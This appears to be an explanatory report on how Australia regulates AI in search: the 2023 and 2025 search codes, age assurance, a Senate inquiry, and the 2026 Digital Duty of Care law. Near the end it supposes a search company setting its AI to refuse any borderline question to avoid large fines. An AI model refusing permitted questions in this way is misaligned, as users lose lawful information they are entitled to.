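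A breach of the standards can also lead to an immediate penalty. If the same model produced the same illegal image on Google's results page and on Gemini's separate site, only the breach on the separate site could be penalised straight away. This difference comes from who wrote each set of rules and is hard to justify by the harm.

eSafety used its new powers over generative AI in September 2025, when it formally warned a British company behind "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. The company later withdrew the services from Australia.

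### The 2025 search code

The 2023 code covers material that is illegal or close to it. A second code for search engines, in force since 27 December 2025, covers material that adults may lawfully see but that Australia considers unsuitable for children: online pornography, other high-impact material such as graphic violence, and simulated gambling. The second code has 25 compliance measures, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* to a Senate inquiry report. Search companies have to comply with both codes.

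The 2025 search code also covers AI search. *The 'Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code' Explainer* (2026), by Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group that opposes the code, describes the code as applying to any technology, "artificial intelligence or otherwise", that returns search results in response to queries. Search companies therefore have to consider pornography in AI answers as well as in links.

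The main change is age assurance, a general term for finding out how old someone is. A company can verify a person's age from a document, estimate it from something like a face or voice, or infer it from signals such as transaction history. The code does not prescribe a method. By 27 June 2026, search engines had to introduce appropriate age assurance for logged-in users and apply their highest safety settings by default to anyone their systems identified as likely to be an Australian child. At a minimum, those settings must filter out pornography and high-impact violence that the company detects in search results, as Biometric Update's *Australia’s safety code for search tools takes effect with age verification rules* reported. Companies must also keep testing and improving their age checks.

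People who are not logged in get weaker protection. eSafety told the inquiry that search engines would blur certain material by default and rank harmful content lower. Digital Rights Watch describes stricter rules, under which search engines have had to keep "safe" search on for logged-out users since 27 December 2025 and verify that people are over 18 before letting them turn it off. That description doesn't match eSafety's account and omits the extra six months that companies had to introduce age checks.

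### The parliamentary inquiry

On 27 August 2025 the Senate asked one of its committees to examine the 2025 search code together with Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The committee received 101 submissions and about 3,400 items of correspondence, many of them apparently part of a campaign. Because it considered the two policies together, some of the evidence that people cite against the search code is about social media.

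Privacy was the main objection. Parliament of Australia's *Issues regarding the implementation of age assurance measures*, the second chapter of the inquiry report, records a warning that Australians would probably have to hand over identity documents or biometric data. Away from Keyboard, which also made a submission, feared that companies would build permanent profiles and collect far more data than they needed to establish someone's age. Digital Rights Watch asked the committee in its submission to reject the code entirely.

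A government-commissioned trial of age assurance technology found no substantial technical barrier to using it in Australia, and found that the systems tested were generally secure. But it also found "concerning evidence" that some providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. Nobody had asked for these tools, but the providers were guessing at what regulators might want later and keeping personal data so they could supply it.

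The warning about identity documents looks somewhat overstated for search. Google and Microsoft already know a lot about people with long-standing accounts and could often infer that they are adults without asking for a document. Many users would then not have to upload one, but the companies would have another use for the profiles that privacy groups object to.

People can also avoid the check by logging out. This makes the code less intrusive for adults, but children can log out too, which makes it less effective because they then face only the blurring and lower rankings.

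The objection about access to information is harder to assess. The Australian Human Rights Commission told the inquiry that it had serious reservations about restricting the right to access information, but it was referring to the social media ban. A search filter could raise a similar problem if it mistakes sexual health advice for pornography, for example. An AI summary could make such mistakes harder to notice, because a user who gets a cautious answer may not know what it left out.

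eSafety answered that many of the age assurance requirements expanded on what search companies already did. In its *Submission to inquiry into the Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025), it described its general approach to regulation as risk-based, balanced and proportionate. The first answer has some force, since "safe search" settings are much older than the code. It doesn't deal with the data that new age checks might require.

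The committee was due to report by 26 November 2025. It concluded that many of the concerns were unresolved, and complained that search and social media companies had given little detail about how they would check ages. It also wrote that age assurance under the search code would begin in a month, although the first chapter of its report gave a later deadline of 27 June 2026.

In the final chapter, *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*, the Parliament of Australia committee made four recommendations. It wanted the government to delay the social media ban until June 2026, stop platforms from exploiting children's data, and legislate a "digital duty of care", and it wanted eSafety to run an education programme. Despite its criticisms, the committee did not ask anyone to withdraw or delay the search code.

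### The Digital Duty of Care

A duty of care would make online services legally responsible for preventing foreseeable harm, instead of giving each part of the industry its own list of measures. The Australian Government promised one in 2024, after an independent review of the Online Safety Act. It formally responded to that review on 14 April 2026 and set out its approach the next month in *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026).

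The exposure draft, a version of the bill published for comment, is dated 8 September 2026. People had until 22 September to respond, according to the law firm Mallesons. That is a short time to review a bill that would replace most of the system described so far.

Parliament passed the amended bill on 25 November, a day after the government made a deal with the Greens. The Senate voted 36 to 23 and the House of Representatives 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Sarah Hanson-Young, who had chaired the 2025 inquiry, negotiated for the Greens. Their amendments raised the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. The existing maximum for disobeying a direction under the search code is A$49.5 million.

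The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would abolish industry codes and standards by repealing the division of the Act that provides for them. This would end both search codes, the 2024 standards and the section 140 test that eSafety applied in 2023. The repeal would take effect 12 months after Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into law, and the new duty would begin the same day. If assent came within weeks of the vote, the codes would last until about the end of 2027.

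The draft has no transitional rule that would keep the codes in force for longer or carry their measures into the new system. Companies would have to comply with the codes until they were repealed. Under Australia's general law on repeals, a company that had disobeyed a direction before then could normally still face a penalty afterwards.

These terms come from the draft bill, which Parliament changed before passing. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026), published a week before the vote, described the bill as replacing "many of the existing regulations". This suggests that the government still meant to move away from the codes, but it doesn't show that the final Act repeals all of them, keeps the 12-month period or lacks transitional rules. The repeal of the search code at the end of 2027 is therefore a projection from the draft and hasn't been confirmed.

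### What would replace the AI duties

The new law covers AI chatbots as well as games and apps. A company would owe the same general duty for a chatbot on its search results page as for one on a separate site, whether or not the chatbot counted as a search engine. The boundary between AI in search and standalone AI should therefore matter much less.

Under the bill, services would have to protect Australians from "seriously harmful material and conduct". The Point's account of this category mentions child sexual abuse material, deepfake nudes and encouragement of violence or terrorism, which together cover most of what the search code calls class 1A material. It is less certain that the bill would cover class 1B material, because that account doesn't mention drug instructions and the bill excludes material connected with public health or harm reduction. A search engine might therefore have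 more freedom to answer questions about using drugs safely.

*Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that companies will also have to assess their risks in writing every year and identify major design changes that create new harms. This is stricter in one respect than the search code, which requires companies to review later features only if they significantly increase risk. An annual assessment could catch a feature that became more dangerous after launch, perhaps because users found a way around its filters.

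The drawback of a general duty is a loss of detail. The search code requires companies to consider classifiers and adversarial testing, to keep CSAM out of AI answers, and to make clear when people are dealing with AI. A general duty might require some of the same precautions, but eSafety would have to argue that they were necessary to meet it. The requirement to tell users that an answer comes from AI seems especially easy to lose, because failing to tell them is not obviously a serious harm.

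The September draft would give eSafety better ways to check what companies were doing. The regulator's staff could use false identities to test a service, and could generate material with AI as long as producing or possessing it was not an offence. They could then test how a search engine responded to a request for terrorist propaganda, but apparently not for child abuse images, which are the search code's most important concern. Approved university researchers could also get access to company data, whereas under the codes they depend on what companies and eSafety choose to release.

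Another part of the draft might affect search engines sooner, because it would take effect the day after Royal Assent. eSafety could order them to remove links to, and "information about", apps or websites that people mainly use to make fake nudes, normally within 24 hours. This part does not mention AI answers, but an answer that recommended a nudify app would seem to be covered. The final law gives eSafety powers over such apps, according to *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026).

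### The arguments for and against the change

The government's case rests largely on the independent review. The Office of Impact Analysis's *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* summarises the review's finding that the existing system had brought important protections but was "no longer sufficient" for the scale and complexity of online harm. The review criticised the focus on removing harmful material and noted that Britain and the European Union had moved to rules that require services to manage risk in advance.

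That criticism only partly applies to the search code, because the code's requirements to test and improve AI models make it more like a duty of care for one industry than a list of material to take down.

The review was more persuasive in arguing that a duty of care could deal with "technologies and harms not yet dreamed of", and it named generative AI among the things that can cause harm. The history of the search code supports this, since Bing's chat was available for more than a year before a code covering it took effect. Under a general duty, Microsoft would have been responsible for the chat's risks from the day it launched, without anyone having to redraft a code.

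But a duty that applies to everything can leave companies unsure what it requires. Ash Johnson and Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, made this objection in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* (2026). They criticised the bill's definitions as too broad and wanted narrower rules aimed at demonstrable harms. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report on the bill, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), has a section on the clarity of the main duty. Inman Grant had herself objected to vague wording in 2023.

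Johnson and Ambrose also warned that the bill threatened encryption and would encourage frivolous lawsuits. Encryption matters a great deal to messaging services but very little to a search engine, which has to read a query to answer it. Lawsuits are more relevant, since the final law, according to a law lecturer quoted by So, aims to let Australians sue over harm from a platform's design. A court could then have to decide whether a search company's AI safeguards were good enough, a question that goes to eSafety first under the codes.

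The loudest objections were about free speech. In the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the opposition argued that the draft gave the communications minister too much power and did too little to protect journalism. In a substantial concession, the government then removed the minister's power to add to the lists of harmful material, and excluded journalism, academic research and some other material from the duty. The opposition still voted against the bill, and its leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship". David Brat, the American ambassador, argued that vague definitions and penalties of up to 5 per cent of global revenue would push platforms to censor lawful speech.

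The free speech objection is weak for the material in the search code, since child abuse images are illegal anyway and the code already restricts terrorist propaganda. It is stronger for the wider range of harms the new law covers. A search company facing a very large fine might set its AI to refuse any borderline question, and would lose little by doing so.

Taylor has promised to repeal the law if the Liberals win the 2028 election. Under the draft's timetable, the codes would already have ended by then. Unless Parliament revived them or passed another law, the repeal would leave Australia with neither a code nor a general duty covering AI in search.
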